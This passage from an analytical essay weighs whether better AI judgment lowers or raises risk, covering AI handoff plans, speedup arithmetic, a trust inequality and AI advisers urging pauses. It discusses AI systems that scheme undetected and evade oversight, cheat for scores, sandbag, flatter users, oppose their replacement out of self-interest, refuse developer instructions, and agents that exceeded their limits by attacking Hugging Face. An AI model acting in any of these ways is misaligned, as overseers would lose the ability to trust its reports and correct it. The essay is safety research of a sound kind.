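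The predictions also transfer between capabilities projects. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes to five small language models. The average correlation between its ranking and the true ranking rose from 0.63 without past results to 0.73 when it could read results from the other four projects. *MLE-World* (2026) reports some transfer to machine learning tasks that the researchers had left out of training. The gains were uneven, and the evidence was weaker for predicting the results of successful runs.

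Companies are already doing this. Ten of the 13 researchers on *Language Models as AI Research World Models* have an Amazon affiliation, and the group's long-term goal is to train dedicated models on large collections of experimental records. In its test of automated research, using records from the same project increased the best improvement found by 15.8 percent, and using records from other projects increased it by 11.6 percent, with the same number of experiments. A safety funder therefore has no good reason to pay for a general version.

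A version limited to alignment experiments may be defensible. On one task in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, the weakest of 13 language models ranked ideas slightly better with past results (0.638) than the strongest did without them (0.621), so much of the benefit came from those results. An alignment team could collect results from experiments on sycophancy or jailbreaks and give them to an existing model, without training a new one or publishing a method for doing so. Past results also seem to help most within the kind of project they came from. They raised the average correlation by 0.27 in the same project and by 0.10 in a different one, although the two averages covered different sets of projects.

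The team could test how well the same model predicts the results of new alignment and pre-training experiments, with and without the team's records. It should stop sharing the records if they improve predictions about pre-training as much as predictions about alignment, and stop collecting them if they improve neither.

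## When better judgment lowers risk and when it raises it

A project can pass every test for spillover and still do no good. It helps only if the AI system uses its better judgment for the purpose people intended (Premise 6) and someone acts on the result. Supporters of this work think it could make people safer in two main ways. AI systems could take over safety research that people have no time to check, or they could advise people to slow down.

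### Why leave safety work to AI systems

Suppose a careful AI company is a few months ahead of a reckless competitor. Before its lead runs out, it has to choose safeguards for its own systems, work out how to train a successor it can trust, and negotiate with the competitor and several governments. Nobody can check most of these decisions in time, and there are too few qualified people to think them all through.

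In their proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny recommend handoff for this situation. They think deferring almost entirely to AI systems is probably the company's best available strategy if it can't buy more time. They also say that doing this in a rush would be hugely risky and that more time would be much better.

The systems would have to not be scheming, and to do good work on questions nobody will check, for the equivalent of years or decades of human research. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that judgment as good as that of top human safety researchers would be enough. Those researchers disagree about a great deal, so their level of judgment might be too low. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that mistakes on the disputed questions might make the work five times slower but probably wouldn't ruin it, and that AI systems could pursue several approaches at once.

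Greenblatt and Stastny also hope that if the first AI systems are trustworthy and wise enough, they will make their successors more so, and that each generation will do the same for the next. They are fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it is to get a good enough start. With a good start, they put the chance of success above 90 percent, even with only about a month's lead, though they add a question mark to the figure. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about subtle mistakes applies here too, since an early mistake could affect every later generation.

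Greenblatt and Stastny want the company to hand off to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed. They expect more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to supervise, and a thief could do more damage with them. They also don't think a stronger system's speed is a good reason to wait for it. If people need several months to prepare a safe handoff, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

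### The numbers behind the argument

In September 2026 a commentator condensed the handoff argument into a diagram and used assumed numbers to show when an early handoff makes sense. In the example, a company has a three-month lead and needs conceptual work that would take people 25 to 125 years. To finish within that lead, it would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people would.

The required speedup is very sensitive to how much time the company has:

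| Time available | Speedup needed for 25 years of work | Speedup needed for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 300 | 1,500 |
| 3 months | 100 | 500 |
| 12 months | 25 | 125 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The diagram's ratio of 100 to 500 assumes the company spends its whole lead on this work. If it spends two of the three months testing whether its systems are scheming, it needs the speedup in the first row.

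The commentator thinks AI systems could be fast enough to speed up research 500-fold. They might think 50 times as fast as people, and replacing 1,000 researchers with 100,000 AI copies might multiply the speed by another 10 to 20. Working around the clock would multiply it by 3. Together these give a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000, so the actual speedup could be several times smaller and still reach 500. But nobody has measured any of these factors on conceptual research, and work that depends on experiments or negotiations would go much more slowly.

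Human checking would use up most of the AI's speed advantage. The commentator guesses that oversight strict enough to contain a scheming system 95 percent of the time might allow a tenfold speedup, but not a hundredfold one. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI works 500 times as fast as people, and checking the work takes people a tenth as long as doing it themselves. The total time is then 1/10 + 1/500 of the original, a speedup of just under 10. For a hundredfold speedup, checking would have to take people 0.8 percent as long as doing the work.

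At ten times human speed, the company would get 2.5 years of work from its three months, which is a tenth of the smaller workload and 2 percent of the larger. If these numbers are right, it has to stop checking most of the work or leave most of it undone. The commentator acknowledges that the ratio could be as low as 10, because the estimate of 100 to 500 doesn't come from any data. At that ratio the workload would be only 2.5 years, and supervised systems could finish it without a full handoff.

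More time also weakens the case for handoff. The last row of the table matches the delay proposed in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group recommends rather than predicts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to be ready for it. With ten years and a tenfold speedup, supervised AI systems could do 100 years of conceptual work, which covers most of the assumed range.

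### How judgment affects the choice of system

Better judgment could let the company hand off to a weaker system. An alignment roadmap that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote to accompany *AI 2040* sets the threshold for handoff at the point where AI systems have just enough general ability to do all the necessary work, provided that developers also make them trustworthy and improve particular skills where needed. The roadmap, which Greenblatt and Larsen call a very rough draft, recommends that the company normally stop making its systems more capable at this point and spend most of its remaining lead on making the handoff safe.

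Systems that program well but do conceptual research badly would reach the threshold late, and by then they might already have made capabilities research extremely fast. Larsen's 80 percent range for the speedup at the threshold is 5 to 100 times, and he is "pretty uncertain" even about that. A company that paused for three months would therefore give up as much research as it could do in 15 months to 25 years without the speedup. It would find the pause much harder to accept at the high end of that range.

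Safety research would probably speed up less than capabilities research. One estimate in the roadmap calculates the safety speedup by raising the speedup in capabilities research labour to the power of 0.6, so when capabilities researchers get 15 times as much done, safety researchers get about 5 times as much done. If the formula held at a capabilities speedup of 100, the safety speedup would be about 16. The exponent of 0.6 is a guess, and training AI systems in conceptual research is an attempt to increase the true value.

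This training can lower the risk of undetected scheming if the company uses it to hand off to a weaker model, but it can raise the risk if the company still hands off to a stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the training the weakest model with good enough judgment for handoff would have a 20 percent chance of undetected scheming. With the training, a weaker model qualifies. Its chance of undetected scheming would otherwise have been 10 percent, but the training raises this to 12 percent because better planning also helps a scheming system avoid detection. Handing off to the weaker model therefore reduces the risk from 20 to 12 percent. If the company instead gives the stronger model the same training and hands off to it, the risk might rise from 20 to 24 percent.

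The commentator lists several conditions under which the argument fails:

- The company never hands off. Human checking then limits how much work gets done, so better AI judgment adds little, though it could still help a scheming system.
- The company hands off on a fixed date, however good its systems' judgment is. It then gets no benefit from being able to use a weaker system.
- The leading company isn't reasonable, and won't slow down to reduce the danger.
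- The company's leaders or a government use the systems to seize power. Forecasting and strategic skill would help them, and they could change any oversight rules that got in their way.

Larger models might also scheme less, for example because they need fewer training examples and developers can prepare those examples more carefully. And if outsiders publish a benchmark for conceptual reasoning, the reckless competitor can use it too, which could shorten the lead.

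The commentator still thinks the handoff argument is broadly correct. But the roadmap says real companies will probably depart from its plan by increasing capabilities past the threshold and handing off too late, without ever deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what is happening. Even if a company follows the plan, the roadmap says the most likely outcome is arguably that misaligned AI takes over, since the plan assumes very little time for safety work. Anyone who funds judgment training because of the handoff argument is therefore relying on a decision that its main proponents don't expect companies to make.

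### How much trust the system needs

We can express the trade-off as an inequality. Let t be the probability that the system is trustworthy. Let g be the amount by which better judgment lowers the chance of catastrophe if the system is trustworthy, and h the amount by which it raises that chance if the system isn't. Better judgment lowers the overall risk when

t × g > (1 − t) × h

If g is 10 percentage points and h is 30, the probability that the system is trustworthy has to be above 75 percent. If g and h are equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

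Without a handoff, g is small because people limit how much work the system can do. After a complete handoff, h may also be small, because a scheming system that nobody checks could probably take control with ordinary judgment. Better judgment adds the most harm when oversight would stop a less skilled system but not a more skilled one. A company could therefore increase its risk by improving a system's judgment while still depending on oversight that barely works.

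The inequality also assumes that training a system to have better judgment doesn't change t. A commenter on the diagram doubts this. A system might not have noticed that its goals differ from its developers' goals, because it is inconsistent or doesn't reflect much on its aims. Better conceptual reasoning could lead it to discover the difference and start scheming. The training would then make the system less trustworthy as well as better at planning.

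Another commenter suggests improving conceptual reasoning early, while models still can't scheme successfully and people can read much of their reasoning, but worries that this would bring dangerous capabilities closer and is undecided. Early training seems safer than late training if t falls as systems become more capable. It would also give researchers time to find out whether better reasoning changes what a system tries to do.

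### Advice to slow down

AI systems could also make people safer by giving advice while people keep making the decisions. Wei Dai proposes this in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. His proposal is for people who are fairly confident that AI systems near human level can be trusted but fear what will follow if those systems start to improve themselves.

Dai had hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy, so that aligned systems could help people through the rest of AI development. He thinks AI systems will be too bad at philosophy by default, and that fixing this may be too hard. High-level strategy also provides little feedback, but he thinks it may be much easier to improve, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and AI systems can build on the smaller-scale planning that developers already know how to train.

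Other people have suggested that AI systems should refuse to do capabilities research. Dai objects that the systems may not recognise that they have a reason to refuse, just as many human researchers don't. He also argues that a system that refuses its developer's instructions is misaligned with that developer, who can probably correct the behaviour by standard methods. He would rather have AI systems give advice and arguments that help people arrange a worldwide pause.

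*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes how such advice might reach the people who need it. AI systems would analyse policies, simulate their consequences and advise decision-makers throughout society. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were likely, systems that reasoned well would notice and warn against it. The essay calls this a "fake story", meaning an illustration of how things might go. It assumes the systems are powerful but not superhuman, and at least somewhat aligned.

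The first risk the essay raises is that developers will train such warnings away because they have a commercial interest in continuing. A commenter on Dai's post fears that this would work and leave the systems strongly biased against accurate assessments of the danger. The feedback asymmetry makes such training easier, because a developer can quickly measure whether a model has stopped recommending a pause but has no comparably quick way to find out whether the recommendation was right.

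Flattery is another problem. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient wants something else and also has duties to the public. A flattering system would tell a worried researcher that a pause is urgent and a chief executive that the company's plan is sound, so neither would learn anything. Researchers could detect flattery by asking the system the same question while posing as users with different opinions.

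Good advice may also reach only some of the people who matter. If different companies and countries use different models, some may slow down while others race ahead. In the essay's terms, a stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by cooperating as long as the others do, so advice that everybody trusts could be enough. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a way to enforce an agreement, because each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. The essay expresses hope that structured debates and new scientific institutions could give different groups a common basis for trust, and predicts that these will be easier to steer than individual models.

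A commenter under *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* objects that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they lack the power to coordinate the rest of the world, and more advice wouldn't give it to them. This seems right about advice that only repeats the warning. But AI systems might help by designing agreements that rivals could verify, or by giving every side the same impartial recommendation. Another commenter thinks an impartial recommendation could be decisive, but isn't sure there is a strategy that a neutral adviser could recommend to everyone.

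AI systems might also oppose further development out of self-interest. David Manheim has pointed out that a model that helps build a better model is building its own replacement. This motive could make warnings more common, but it would make them less informative, since a system protecting itself would recommend a pause whether or not a pause was wise. People would have to judge the argument for the pause on its merits.

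Dai acknowledges that misaligned systems would use better strategy against people. One of his commenters adds that a moderately misaligned system might be good enough at strategy to work out how to keep its successors aligned with its own goals. It could then improve itself without the risk of replacement that might otherwise have deterred it.

Even so, advice requires less trust than handoff, because people can examine the arguments, compare several systems and reject a recommendation. If they pause unnecessarily, they can usually resume, although a pause by only one company might let a reckless competitor overtake it. Mistaken reassurance is more dangerous, so an adviser's recommendation to continue needs stronger evidence than one to stop. Advice loses its advantage over handoff if the system becomes so persuasive that people no longer judge its arguments independently.

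### Ability or trustworthiness

People who work on these plans disagree about whether ability or trustworthiness will be harder to get. The post on differential acceleration describes trustworthiness as the tighter bottleneck. The roadmap partly agrees, saying that most of the difficulty in a safe handoff is probably making sure the systems aren't scheming. But in the earlier proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny also find it plausible that good conceptual research and good epistemics are a large part of the difficulty.

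Dai gives ability more weight because he expects even aligned systems to be too bad at philosophy to guide later development. In an online discussion, the *AI 2040* team agreed that making AI systems competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. *AI 2040* relies on people having many years to work on this problem with systems of roughly human ability. One commenter under Dai's post instead expects a shortage of advice that rival groups can verify and trust. The commenter thinks strategic skill will mostly improve as models become more capable, while trusted advice will require new auditing methods and new institutions.

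Current systems fall short on both judgment and trustworthiness. The agents whose research papers both graders rejected seemed to lack judgment, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face couldn't be trusted to stay within their limits. We can't infer from either case which shortcoming will remain when handoff becomes possible, because companies have commercial reasons to fix both.

It can also be hard to tell whether better judgment would lower risk or raise it. A model that writes a weak argument for a safety plan may be unable to write a better one, may have learned to write what graders approve of, or may be holding back its best work. More training in judgment could fix the first problem but might make the other two harder to detect.

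The roadmap describes five situations a company might be in, with a nickname for each. The effects of better judgment in the table are inferences from the arguments above.

| Situation | Likely effect of better judgment |
|---|---|
| Systems aren't scheming, but their work on hard-to-check questions looks good and is poor (Slopolis) | Lowers risk by correcting the main fault |
| Systems seem trustworthy, and developers can rule out scheming for now (Easyland) | Lowers risk if the systems help prepare for less predictable successors |
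| Systems aren't scheming, but they openly cheat to get high scores (Hackistan) | Helps little until developers stop the cheating |
| Systems are scheming and nobody has caught them (Lurkville) | Raises risk |
| Developers repeatedly catch systems scheming but can't stop it (Schemeria) | Raises risk, though developers at least know they have a problem |

A company would most like to tell Slopolis from Lurkville, because better judgment lowers risk in Slopolis and raises it in Lurkville. But the two can look alike from the outside, since in both, tests find no clear scheming and the systems' safety research disappoints people who examine it closely.

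Greenblatt and Stastny would therefore work on both judgment and scheming while the company is unsure whether its systems are scheming, even though some results may not carry over if they are. If there is clear evidence of scheming, they would shift effort from judgment to eliminating it. They also allow for a partial handoff, in which people might keep the strategic decisions and leave other work to AI. The company could start with tasks where mistakes are reversible, and wait for better evidence that the AI can be trusted before handing over the rest.
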